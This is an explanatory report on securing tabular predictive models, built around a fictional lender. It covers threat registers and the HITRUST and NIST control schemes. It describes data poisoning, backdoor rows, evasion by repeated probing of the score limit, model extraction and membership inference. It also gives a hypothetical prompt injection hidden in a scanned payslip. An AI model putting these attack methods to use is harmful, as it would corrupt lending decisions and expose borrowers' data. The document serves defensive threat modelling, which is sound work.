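# Security assurance for predictive machine-learning models trained on company tables

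## Predictive models on company tables, and where ordinary software security stops

A predictive model is a machine-learning model that takes one row of data and returns a class, a score or a number, such as "fraud", a 7% chance of default or 14 days until a pump fails. Companies train these models on their tables of customers, loans, patients and machines, and use them to decide whom to lend to, which payments to hold and which parts to replace. HITRUST, a body that certifies the security of IT systems, describes predictive AI as machine-learning models for structured data, "typically trained on an organization's enterprise tabular data", and lists the software libraries scikit-learn and XGBoost among its examples. *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions credit underwriting and the screening of job applications. Predictive systems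 get less attention than generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, but they still accounted for most industrial uses of AI according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them.

### A lending model, from table to prediction

Suppose a lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to default within twelve months. This example and its numbers are invented. The lender has a table of 200,000 past loans to learn from, with one row per loan. Forty numeric columns, called features, hold what the lender knew when it made the loan, such as income, existing debt and months since the last missed payment. One more column, called the label, records whether the borrower defaulted in the first twelve months.

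Next, a program trains the model by searching for the settings, or parameters, that bring its predictions closest to the labels. The lender's data scientists hold back some loans to test the result on, and which loans they should hold back depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark from the company Prior Labs, the University of Freiburg and others, gives the example of two analysts who share one table of transactions. The analyst who investigates past fraud can test on a random sample, but the one who wants to block new fraud has to test on transactions later than the training data, because a random sample would make some models look better than they are. The lender scores future applicants, so it should train on older loans and test on newer ones.

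The training program then writes the model to a file. The lender uses gradient-boosted trees, so the file is a long list of numbers that specify which column to look at, which threshold to compare it with, and how much to add to the score. Nobody chose these numbers by hand, and hardly anybody reads them. A prediction service loads the file. Outside brokers send it an applicant's 40 values through an API (an interface through which one program calls another) and get back a probability of default.

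Every month a scheduled job pulls a fresh table from the operational database that loan officers write to all day, trains a new model and replaces the old file. A loan's label becomes final only after twelve months, so the newest loans in the table are always about a year old. Vassilev and colleagues divide this life cycle into a training stage and a deployment stage. NIST (2026), in a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, adds model maintenance, which includes the monthly retraining.

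### How the main types of model reach a prediction

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₀x₄₀))

A sum of −2.2 gives a default probability of about 10%. If a recent missed payment adds 0.7 to the sum, the probability rises to about 18%. Training on the lender's table would set only 41 numbers, which makes the model easy to inspect. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues note in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) that linear and logistic models remain the reference for regulators and industry in credit risk, while gradient boosting has often been the strongest machine-learning competitor.

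A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to single columns, such as whether debts exceed 45% of income or whether the applicant missed a payment in the last six months, and outputs a number. One tree is crude, so a tree ensemble combines many. A random forest averages trees grown on different random samples of the table. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The lender's model sums the numbers from all its trees and turns the total into a probability with the same curve that logistic regression uses. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of tree ensembles to these single-column tests, which cope well with mixed column types, missing entries and irregular scales.

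The developer of a tabular foundation model pretrains it once on a very large number of other tables. Its parameters then stay fixed, with no training on the lender's task. At prediction time the user supplies the labelled rows and the new row together, and the model estimates p(y | x, D), the probability of label y for the new row x given the labelled rows D. Kong and colleagues' model, TabFM, has about 400 million parameters and was pretrained only on synthetic tables. Kong and Das (2026) announced in *Introducing TabFM* that analysts can call it with a simple SQL query inside BigQuery, Google's cloud data warehouse. A company can therefore rely on a predictive model without running a training job or storing a model file, and an inventory based on training jobs and model files will miss it.

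The type of model also affects where customer data has to be kept. With logistic regression or trees, the lender can keep the loan table off the prediction server after training. A tabular foundation model needs the labelled rows, or something computed from them, for every prediction. The software in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) processes the training rows once and caches the resulting arrays of numbers, so it can score a new row in well under a second. An attacker who breaks into such a server finds material derived from customer records. Any change to the labelled rows also alters the predictions as soon as the cache refreshes, without a training run in between when someone might have checked the data.

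Researchers have not settled which type of model predicts best, and the leader changes every few months. Baesens and colleagues ran 33 classification methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, did best on average, with the largest gains on small tables and on tables with very few defaults. On the 142 datasets of *Beyond IID*, foundation models matched or beat the alternatives up to 100,000 rows. They lost to conventional trees and neural networks on larger tables, and on tasks where the model must predict for groups it has never seen, such as a new hospital. By September 2026 Prior Labs had a newer model in first place overall on that benchmark, though tuned neural networks still led on large tables and on tables where models were tested on later data. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a rival foundation model, still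 describes boosted trees as "highly competitive". The lender has 200,000 rows and future applicants to score, so its conventional choice is probably a decent one, but these results don't show that it is the most accurate.

### What ordinary security already covers

All of this runs on ordinary computers. HITRUST starts from the position that AI systems are still IT systems and need conventional controls, a control being any safeguard, technical or organisational, that an assessor can check. NIST's outline rests on the same premise. It is an overlay, meaning a set of additions and adjustments for one kind of system, and it assumes that the organisation already has a baseline of ordinary controls in place. (The outline is a discussion draft from January 2026. The project behind it now goes by the name NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order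 told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".)

For the lender the baseline does a great deal of the work. An intruder who copies the whole loan table from an unpatched database server probably does more damage, with less skill, than most of the attacks that are peculiar to models. Most baseline controls also extend to the model without much strain:

| Ordinary control | What it does for the lender | How it extends to the model |
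|---|---|---|
| Access control | Keeps unauthorised people out of the loan database, the training code and the model file | NIST suggests separate, non-shared identities for the training pipeline and the prediction service |
| Patching | Closes known flaws in operating systems, databases and libraries | NIST wants vulnerability scans to take in machine-learning libraries and to follow significant model or pipeline changes |
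| Encryption | Makes stolen disks and intercepted traffic unreadable | HITRUST requires it for stored AI assets and for traffic to and from the model |
| Logging | Records log-ins, file changes and API calls | HITRUST adds the model's inputs and outputs |
| Backups | Restore a lost database or server | HITRUST adds the AI system's own assets, such as model files |

### Where it stops

Suppose the lender had written its lending rule as code that refuses anyone whose debts exceed 45% of income. Changing the rule would require changing a line of code, and a reviewer would see the change. The trained model instead learns something like that rule from the 200,000 rows. If a loan officer relabels several hundred defaulted loans as repaid, the next monthly run may produce a different rule, even though the code is identical, the servers are fully patched and every log-in was legitimate. *Data poisoning*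 means altering training or context data so that the model learns or predicts what the attacker wants.

An attacker can also exploit the learned rule without changing it. *Evasion* means altering an input at prediction time so that the model misjudges it. For example, a broker might adjust an applicant's figures until the score drops below the lender's limit. Researchers have demonstrated both poisoning and evasion on tables. Vassilev and colleagues cite poisoning of models for healthcare and business, and evasion of models in finance.

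This sort of harm does not require an attacker. HITRUST notes that unintentional changes to training data can alter a system's performance just as fundamentally as intentional ones, and NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. For example, if an engineer changes a lender's pipeline to fill in missing incomes with zero instead of the average, the lender may score a whole class of applicants differently. In an ordinary change review, reviewers would check that the pipeline still runs but would have no particular reason to check whether the scores had changed.

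Disclosure is a separate problem. Database permissions control who can read a borrower's row, but the prediction service answers outsiders, and every answer depends on what the model learned from those rows. *Membership inference* means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Someone who already has a person's details could use it to learn that the person once borrowed from the lender. *Model extraction* means copying a model's function or parameters by querying it. A competitor could use it to obtain the lender's scoring method, and a dishonest broker could use it to get a private copy to practise on. Encryption does not help much, because the service has to decrypt each request to answer it. Vassilev and colleagues add that even when cryptographic methods keep the data secret throughout training, people who query the finished model may still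 be able to extract information about that data.

*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them that can make a model less accurate. The lender's model file gives the same score to the same row in June as it did in January, and a checksum will confirm that the file is unchanged. Meanwhile, interest rates have risen, a new broker has started sending in younger applicants, and a score that used to mean a 10% chance of default now means 15%. HITRUST lists drift among the reasons why AI systems may need more frequent maintenance than other software. Security teams can easily overlook it because it usually has no attacker behind it. Vassilev and colleagues leave failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, out of their catalogue, so a team that works only from a list of attacks won't find drift there.

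The usual remedy for drift is retraining, but frequent retraining weakens the protection from poisoning because any false rows reach the live model sooner. If the lender retrains rarely, the model becomes outdated. Even monthly retraining does not fully prevent this, because when labels take a year to settle, a new model still reflects last year's borrowers.

### Security and assurance

A lender that closes some of these gaps becomes more secure, but its regulator, brokers and board may still lack good reason to believe so. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that controls exist and work. Suppose the lender states that no broker can make more than 1,000 API calls a day. An assessor would want to see the setting, confirm that the 1,001st call fails, and check the logs for signs that anyone switched the limit off during the year.

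HITRUST argues that the industry has plenty of AI standards but lacks a reliable way to check whether the controls in them operate. HITRUST sells such checks, so it has a commercial interest in making this argument. Its certification does reflect the dependence of AI security on ordinary software security. HITRUST will not certify the AI part of a system alone, and adds the model-specific requirements to an assessment of the wider IT system. There are 36 of these requirements for a predictive model, and more if the data or the model is confidential.

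Research on defences gives better evidence for the same concern. Cryptographers can prove that some of their algorithms are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable information-theoretic proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, so most defences rely on having worked when tested, which has often been weak evidence. They describe how one group of researchers got past 13 published defences against evasion by designing attacks around each defence, whereas earlier tests had tended to assume weaker attackers. Much of that research concerned image classifiers, and the exact numbers may not carry over to boosted trees on loan data. Still, if a vendor says its model is robust, the lender should ask who tried to break it and whether they knew how the defence worked.

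## Mapping who could attack the model and through which route

Before the lender asks whether a defence works, it needs to know who the defence is meant to stop. Who could attack the model depends mostly on who has access to it. Brokers, loan officers, engineers and competitors reach the model by different routes and want different things from it.

### Following the data

The lender first maps the path of a row of data from where someone types it in to the decision it affects. The path runs from the operational database through the monthly training job, which relies on open-source libraries, to the model file and the prediction service that brokers query.

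The next step is to mark every point where someone can write data, query the model, or read or replace the model file. These should include points used by people with legitimate access, such as loan officers.

The route from brokers to the training table is easy to leave out of the map. A loan approved today becomes a row in that table about a year later, so brokers can add training data even though none of them has a database password. They cannot enter the label directly, but they can influence it, because it only records whether the borrower defaulted within twelve months. A fraud ring that keeps up its payments for a year and then stops will enter the table as a set of good loans.

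Finally, the lender asks who would gain from misusing each marked point, and how much. Suppose a broker earns $400 per approved loan and the lender turns down 20 of that broker's applicants a month (these numbers are also invented). Getting half of them approved would earn the broker another $4,000 a month. A competitor would gain less from copying the model, because it would have to pay staff to copy something fitted to another lender's borrowers, and it probably has a loan table of its own. Both can find a way to query the model, but the broker has a much stronger incentive to misuse it.

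### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

People drawing such a diagram will only think of attacks they have heard of, so they should check it against a catalogue. NIST AI 100-2 E2025, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks on predictive AI by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack happens. There are three goals. An availability attack makes the system useless to everyone, an integrity attack makes it produce the predictions the attacker wants, and a privacy attack, which security teams would normally call an attack on confidentiality, extracts information about the training data or the model.

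| Goal | Attack | What the attacker needs | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Availability poisoning | Control of part of the training data | A disgruntled employee flips labels all over the table until the scores are worthless |
| Integrity | Evasion | Control of the input row, often with query access | A broker adjusts an applicant's figures until the score falls below the limit |
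| Integrity | Targeted poisoning | Control of part of the training data | An employee marks one broker's defaulted loans as repaid, so similar applicants score better |
| Integrity | Backdoor poisoning | Control of both training data and input row | Someone plants rows in which 37-month loans are always repaid, then applies for 37-month loans |
| Privacy | Membership inference | Query access | Someone checks whether a neighbour once borrowed from the lender |
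| Privacy | Data reconstruction | Query access, often with partial knowledge of the record | An outsider who knows most of a borrower's details works out the income |
| Privacy | Property inference | Query access | A competitor estimates what share of the borrowers are self-employed |
| Privacy | Model extraction | Query access | A competitor trains a copy on the service's answers |

Two further capabilities matter for the diagram: control of the model's parameters, for example by replacing the model file, and control of the source code, including third-party libraries. The catalogue's "label limit" category covers attackers who can insert training rows but cannot choose the labels, which is roughly the brokers' position. The table leaves out energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make a model run slowly and consume more energy. Researchers developed these for neural networks that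 process images and language, and a tree ensemble does nearly the same amount of computation for every row.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, as would a data scientist who leaves with the model file and the training table. A black-box attacker, such as a broker, can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box covers everything in between, such as a competitor who knows that the lender uses boosted trees and has similar loans to practise on. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but an attacker who extracts a good copy of the model gets closer to white-box knowledge.

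(Anyone who copies the catalogue's attack identifiers into a register should check them first. In June 2025 NIST posted a notice of an error on the page of Vassilev and colleagues where the index of attacks begins.)

### How often these attacks happen

Nobody has a good estimate for predictive models trained on company tables. The available evidence covers who could attack AI systems, which breached companies had an AI system among the targets, and which incidents became public.

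In the most detailed survey of access, now three years old, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 271 people who worked with AI in industry (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Of these, 32.8% let third parties both query the model and see its outputs, while 25.1% gave them no access. Only 6.6% said third parties could access the training data. Grosse and colleagues also cite real cases of poisoning and evasion from an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), which asked practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. The 2023 access figures are less useful to the lender because fewer than 5% of respondents worked in finance and insurance. The questionnaire also grouped clients with employees as insiders, so the third-party figures don't cover loan officers and may not cover brokers.

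The survey is more useful for checking what researchers assume. In most of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with practice, the attacks altered 10–30% of the training data, which few outsiders could do to a real company. But a percentage of the whole table can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose 10,000 of the lender's 200,000 loans (5%) defaulted. An employee who relabels 400 of those defaults has altered 0.2% of the table but 4% of the defaults. If all 400 belong to a group of borrowers with only 1,000 defaults, the model loses 40% of its examples of default in that group.

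Query limits may also fail to stop an attacker. In the survey, 15.6% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries and 15.5% set no limit. Vassilev and colleagues write that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a broker limited to 1,000 calls a day could still make enough for an attack.

Newer surveys of practitioners do not fill the gap. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes a survey with 12 participants, ten of whom had worked with decision trees, but the sample is too small to estimate rates. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. These concerns do not show how often each attack occurs.

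IBM's annual study of data breaches has a much larger sample. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), more than 20% of organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. A year earlier, the figure was 13% of 600 organisations, according to American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*. But all 602 organisations in the 2026 sample had suffered some kind of breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, so a lender cannot read the 20% as its own chance of an attack. The category "AI models or applications" also includes chatbots. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach by model inversion, which uses a model to rebuild features of its training data, at $6 million, but this does not show how often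 such breaches happen.

Few attacks on AI systems are publicly documented. For *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six databases of AI and cyber incidents in November 2023 for cases where somebody had deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI component itself and caused demonstrable harm. Six incidents qualified, and none involved a model trained on company tables. In two of the patterns they found, a Twitter chatbot was poisoned and users got past the content filters of Facebook and TikTok. In the incident closest to finance, attackers hijacked a camera feed to defeat the face recognition on a Chinese local-government tax system, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Another 27 incidents came close to qualifying, most of them demonstrations by people who meant no harm. Tuovinen and Halunen conclude that the problem is currently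 small, but accept that their search probably missed some cases.

It probably missed the cases a lender would care about most. A lender that finds a broker tuning applications will usually treat the matter as loan fraud and has little reason to report it to an AI incident database. Poisoning of a loan table might go unnoticed, and most of what was noticed would look like bad record-keeping.

Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. They describe real cases, including large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter and misleading ransomware samples sent to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware. In both cases, outsiders got their data into training because the operators kept updating their models with whatever came in. The lender also updates its model with incoming data, once a month, and its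 loan officers could add misleading data from inside the company.

### Why bother, when passwords are easier to steal?

There is plenty of evidence that criminals have simpler methods than machine-learning attacks. Phishing was still the leading way into breached organisations, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites 3,809 security incidents and 1,300 confirmed breaches in finance and insurance from Verizon's 2026 breach report. Breaches of AI systems also mostly start outside the model. IBM's Japanese announcement of its 2026 study attributes 27% of them to compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and another 27% to misconfigured cloud services. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, according to ASIS International's *Average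 Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, 2024) traced many of 32 AI security incidents to a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy.

The sceptic is right about technique, and a lender with weak passwords should fix those first. But attacking a model usually takes no machine-learning skill, contrary to what the objection assumes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. People also used wigs and masks against the identity checks of ID.me, a face recognition service that screened claims for US unemployment benefits. The service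 found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020.

On a loan table, ordinary fraud and evasion overlap. A broker who doubles an applicant's income on the form is committing ordinary fraud, which the lender can address by asking for payslips. A broker who submits the same applicant thirty times, changing one field at a time to see what moves the score, is exploiting what the model has learned. Each value may be plausible or even true, such as a slightly longer term or a slightly smaller loan, so payslips won't catch this and the lender would have to notice the repeated submissions.

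An intruder with a loan officer's stolen password can attack the model as well as download customer records. The lender's ordinary controls have some chance of detecting the download. But relabeling a few hundred loans to alter the model's lending rule looks like a loan officer's normal work, so the lender may go on using the altered rule for months.

### A threat register for the lender

The lender can now record its findings in a threat register, a list of the attacks it takes seriously. The lender is fictional, as are the entries and ratings below.

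| Attacker | Access | Goal | Component | Likelihood | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker who misstates income | Sends applications | Commission on loans the lender would refuse | Input row | High | Medium: one bad loan at a time |
| Broker who resubmits an applicant to find the limit | Sends applications, sees scores | The same, on a larger scale | Prediction service | Medium | Medium, or high if brokers share the recipe |
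| Employee who edits repayment labels | Writes to the loan database | Hide bad loans or favour a broker | Training labels | Medium | High: affects every similar applicant after the next retraining |
| Ring that pays for twelve months, then stops | Gets loans approved | Make its own kind of applicant look safe | Training rows | Low | High |
| Intruder with an engineer's password | Writes to model storage | Extortion, or approvals for accomplices | Model file | Low | High |
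| Supplier of a tampered library | Code runs inside the training job | Steal passwords and data | Training code | Medium | High |
| Competitor who copies the model | Queries through a cooperative broker | Obtain the scoring method | Prediction service | Low | Medium |
| Person who already has someone's details | Queries through a broker's account | Learn whether that person borrowed | Training data, through the prediction service | Low | Low for the lender, possibly serious for the borrower |

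The likelihood ratings are judgements about how many people have the access, what they would gain and how much skill they need. Misstating income is rated "high" because every broker can do it and brokers are paid per loan. The tampered library takes skill but is still rated "medium", because one attack can reach many companies, including ones the attacker has never heard of. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into two published versions of LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool, and stole credentials from thousands of organisations. The rating for label edits is the least certain, because no survey above measures how often employees make them. The lender's own history of internal fraud is probably a better guide than anything published.

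HITRUST requires less detail but sets a timetable. For certification, a register must contain at least a description of each AI-specific threat and the component it affects, such as training data, models or APIs, but does not have to name attackers or rate likelihood. The organisation must identify threats before deploying new models, at least every six months afterwards, and whenever a security incident involves the AI system. Assessors can check a sample of entries for both fields and confirm that someone reviewed the register on schedule. A company cannot rely on its cloud provider's certification to meet this requirement, so a lender that rents its model still needs its own register.

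A second requirement covers threat modelling, in which the organisation evaluates its exposure to each threat, identifies the countermeasures it already has, and decides which others it needs given its tolerance for risk. Reviews follow the same timetable, but a newly identified threat also triggers one. The likelihood and damage columns are useful here because without them the lender has no obvious way to decide which countermeasure to pay for first.

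With monthly retraining, a literal reading of "prior to deployment of new models" could require a fresh review twelve times a year, and a team that repeats a long exercise every month will soon start copying last month's answers. A sensible reading might require a short monthly check for changes to data sources, features, brokers or access rights, with a full review twice a year and whenever the check finds a change. The lender should agree this reading with its assessor beforehand.

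### Threat lists written for chatbots

Recent threat lists are often written for chatbots, so copying one into the register for a predictive model can add threats that don't apply. HITRUST's requirement, for instance, gives evasion, poisoning and prompt injection together as examples. Prompt injection means inserting unauthorized instructions into the text that a language model reads. The lender's model reads 40 numbers and has no instructions to override. Five of HITRUST's 13 threats don't apply to it: prompt injection and the four that HITRUST's *Appendix AI security threats* groups as inherent to current language models, such as confabulation (confident false statements) and the generation of harmful code.

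Missing rows are worse than irrelevant ones, which waste some time. The index of Vassilev and colleagues lists evasion and model extraction under predictive AI but not under generative AI. A lender that copied the generative half would have no row for the broker who tunes applications or the competitor who copies the model. Its list would include data poisoning, but the examples would probably involve web pages rather than repayment labels.

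For every row, the lender should be able to point to a component in its own data-flow diagram and name somebody who can reach it. "Confabulation" fails this test because no part of the system writes statements. For more candidates, the lender could turn to ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI. *SAFE-AI Full Report* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) combines ATLAS with NIST's standards so that organisations identify AI-specific threats systematically when they select controls.

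The test can also return a chatbot threat to the list. If the lender starts using a language model to read scanned payslips and fill in the income column, an applicant could hide an instruction in the payslip that makes the language model enter a false income. The boosted trees would receive that income as an ordinary number. Prompt injection would then need its own row, with the payslip reader as the component.

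## Choosing controls from the published assessment schemes

The lender needs controls for the eight attacks in its register. Several organisations have published lists of controls, and brokers, regulators and investors will trust one of these more readily than a list the lender wrote for itself. Two of them, HITRUST's AI security assessment and NIST's draft overlay, cover predictive models in enough detail to be worth working through item by item. Only the HITRUST assessment can lead to a certificate.

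### Three questions that set the number of requirements

HITRUST certifies organisations that deploy AI systems, not those that only use another company's. The lender qualifies, since one of HITRUST's own examples is a loan company whose software uses only hand-written rules to recommend approvals to a loan officer. A job board whose staff upload résumés to another company's chatbot does not qualify, because it has no AI system of its own.

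There are 44 AI requirements in total. An organisation finds out which of them it has to meet by answering three questions:

1. What type of model does the system use? A rule-based system gets 27 requirements, which HITRUST calls the base. A predictive model gets nine more, making 36, and a generative model gets a further five, making 41.
2. Did anyone use confidential or legally protected data to train or tune the model, or to supplement its prompts?
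3. Does the organisation keep the model's architecture and parameters confidential?

The lender's model is predictive, which answers the first question. The answer to the second is yes, because the loan table records people's incomes and debts. The answer to the third is also yes, because the register includes a competitor who wants to copy the scoring method. With these answers, HITRUST's count is 40.

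A lender that uses a tabular foundation model should answer yes to the second question, because the labelled rows it supplies at prediction time are customer records that affect every prediction. It might hesitate because those rows are not training data, tuning data or additions to a prompt in the usual sense.

The 27 base requirements would suit almost any AI system. They include the threat register, yearly security training, version control, approval of model changes, checks on suppliers and downloaded software, limits on API calls, logs of inputs and outputs, monthly monitoring, incident plans and backups.

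The nine extra requirements apply because a predictive model learns from data. HITRUST notes when an assessment includes each requirement, and these notes identify eight of the nine. The ninth, in the last row of the table, is an inference.

| Requirement | What the lender has to do |
|---|---|
| Link between dataset, pipeline and model | Record which version of the loan table and which pipeline settings produced each monthly model |
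| Access to AI data | Give each person only the access to training and test data that their job needs, with multi-factor log-in or similar protection |
| Access to AI models | Apply the same rule to anyone who can open or change the deployed model |
| Catalogue of trusted data sources | List the sources approved for training and review the list every six months |
| Inventory of AI data | Record where each dataset came from and how sensitive it is, and review this every six months |
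| Dataset sanitisation | Check training data for suspicious values or patterns before use, and remove the anomalous entries |
| Additional training-data measures | Evaluate every six months whether the model needs special measures against evasion and poisoning, and carry out any that it needs |
| Model card | Publish a short document on the model's purpose, training, test results and limits |
| Constraints on data | Check the laws, contracts and copyrights that apply before using the data, and at least yearly after that |

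HITRUST's requirement on data constraints is the most likely candidate for the ninth place. It is one of the scheme's two legal requirements. The other covers the obligations that apply to developing and deploying the system, and would be equally relevant to rule-based software.

Two of the nine requirements need some care. One requires the lender to evaluate whether it needs additional training-data measures, document the evaluation and act on it, so the lender could comply by writing down good reasons for doing nothing. That may be the right decision, because one of the techniques HITRUST suggests is randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over many slightly altered copies of an input, and HITRUST's glossary defines it with reference to ImageNet, a collection of photographs rather than tables. Anyone relying on the certificate should still ask to see the evaluation, because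 the certificate alone does not show that the lender made its model harder to fool.

The model card must describe the training data and methods, but because the lender's model is confidential, the lender must also limit the release of information about the training data and the algorithm. It can probably meet both requirements by sharing the card only with people inside the company, its regulator and its assessor. It should settle this with the assessor before the assessment starts.

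### Where the counts disagree

Because the lender answered yes to two questions, it must also encrypt stored data and models, return less precise scores, review its training data for fields it could drop or anonymise, and limit what it publishes about the system.

HITRUST is not consistent about when these apply. It gives the totals in a table, describes the effect of each question separately, and attaches the notes to individual requirements. For a predictive model, the three work out as follows:

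| Sensitive data? | Confidential model? | Count table | Descriptions of the questions | Notes on each requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Yes | No | 38 | 39 | 39 |
| No | Yes | 38 | 38 | 39 |
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 39 to 41 | 40 |

According to the notes, encryption and reduced precision apply if the data is sensitive or the model is confidential. The review of training data applies only if the data is sensitive, and the limit on publication only if the model is confidential. Either condition alone therefore adds three requirements, and both together add four. According to the descriptions, however, sensitive data adds three requirements and a confidential model adds two. They don't specify how many of these overlap, so the last row gives a range.

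The table and the notes agree on the lender's row. For a hospital that trained a model on patient records and published its design, one gives 38 requirements and the other gives 39. The hospital should follow the notes, since they at least name the requirement in dispute.

The count would rise if the lender added a language model to read payslips. An organisation with several models in one assessment ticks every type it uses and answers the other two questions for the most demanding model. The lender would then face all 44 requirements. The four newcomers cover changes to the language model's tools, the access it has to data and functions, and the encoding and filtering of its output. (Here too the numbers are off by one: HITRUST counts five requirements as specific to generative AI, but only four carry a note to that effect.)

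### Newer versions and the real workload

All these figures come from version 11.4.0 of HITRUST's control framework, the CSF. In May 2026 HITRUST released version 11.8.0, which it now requires for new assessments of the two smaller types, called e1 and i1. It is unclear whether the update changed the AI counts. The consulting firm Crowe (2026) reports that the new version added a mapping to a list of the top ten risks for language-model applications and merged some overlapping requirements, which could have changed the totals. HITRUST itself warned in the original specification that the number might differ in later versions. To get the current number, the lender should enter its three answers in MyCSF, HITRUST's assessment software, and count the requirements it returns.

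The 40 AI requirements are only part of the work, because the AI assessment has to accompany a general one. The e1 assessment has 43 requirements as of version 11.7, down from 44 when HITRUST wrote the AI specification, and the i1 has 182. The lender therefore faces about 83 requirements with an e1 and about 222 with an i1. This difference matters more than the dispute over 38 or 39. A lender that picks the e1 to save effort gets the same AI requirements but a much thinner check of the databases and servers the model depends on.

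### Thirteen threats, without drift

HITRUST ties its requirements to 13 threats, which it compiled from 22 published sources. Eight apply to predictive models:

- denial of AI service, meaning a flood of requests that slows or stops the system
- evasion
- model inversion
- model extraction and theft
- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning tampering with the trained model or replacing its file
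- compromised training datasets from third parties
- compromised models or code from third parties

The other five are prompt injection, confabulation, disclosure of sensitive information in generated output, excessive agency (a generative system taking actions nobody authorised) and generation of harmful code.

Membership inference is not on the list. The nearest entry is model inversion, and some of the same controls help against both. But inversion reconstructs what typical training records look like, whereas the person in the lender's register wants to know whether one particular neighbour is among those records. A lender that tested only for inversion could miss a membership inference risk.

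Drift is also missing, so the lender does not have to compare its predictions with what borrowers later did. It has to monitor inputs and outputs at least monthly, but only for signs of attack or compromise and to confirm that its filters work. A lender could therefore hold a valid certificate while its model badly underestimated the risk of default. The lender's board will probably take "AI security certification" to mean that somebody has checked whether the model still works, although HITRUST is open about covering only security, and an inaccurate model is arguably a business problem.

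### NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI

NIST uses SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, rather than a separate list for AI, and explains how to apply selected controls to a predictive model. The drafters matched the attacks catalogued by Vassilev and colleagues to controls, identified the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailored the selection to two use cases.

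The first use case is predictive maintenance. A model reads sensor data, predicts which equipment will fail and automatically creates work orders. The organisation updates the model with the repairs that proved necessary. The second is recruitment, where a model scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and screens out the rest. The organisation updates that model after interviews and hires. Both use cases cover models that run on the organisation's own computers and models hosted by a supplier.

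The lender's case is closer to the recruiter's. In both, outsiders with something to gain supply the input, and the organisation learns the outcome only for the people it accepted. The maintenance case is a poorer guide because its input comes from vibration sensors on a pump rather than from people with a reason to mislead the model, though somebody could still tamper with a sensor.

NIST assumes that the organisation has rated its system "moderate impact", the middle of three levels, and has implemented all the ordinary controls that SP 800-53B prescribes for that level. This is routine for a US federal agency, but a private lender may never have used SP 800-53. It would first have to compare its existing controls with the moderate baseline, which could easily take longer than all the work the overlay adds. NIST has said that it will revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives.

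The January 2026 outline contains 11 drafted controls. Five are already in the moderate baseline: least privilege, baseline configuration, impact analysis, vulnerability scanning and automated real-time monitoring. For these, NIST explains how to extend existing practice to models, data pipelines and machine-learning libraries. The other six would be new to an organisation that had implemented only the baseline.

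Three of the six mainly govern how developers build the model. SA-11(02), on threat modelling and vulnerability analysis, requires developers to update their understanding of threats from development to deployment, and to track weaknesses in the model, datasets and tools. SA-15(01), on quality metrics, requires the organisation to set standards for the reliability of its training data and for resilience to known attacks, and to hold back any model that misses them. For example, the lender might block a monthly model from going live if small changes to the input turn more than an agreed share of test refusals into approvals. SA-15(08), on reusing threat information, requires developers to apply lessons from one predictive system to the next. If someone tampers with the labels of the lender's fraud model, the people who maintain the credit model should hear about it.

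The other three mainly protect the system in use. SC-05(03) is about detecting denial of service, but NIST extends it to uncontrolled queries, manipulated inputs and data that could corrupt the model. Activity outside known limits should trigger an alert. NIST also warns that uncontrolled rounds of retraining could overload the system and cause an outage.

SC-07(10), on preventing exfiltration, ordinarily applies to copying files out of the network. The draft extends it to information that escapes through normal use of the application, including details of the algorithm and the training data, and recommends testing for such leaks. Although the draft is about predictive AI, NIST explains the risk by quoting a passage on language models from the generative half of Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue.

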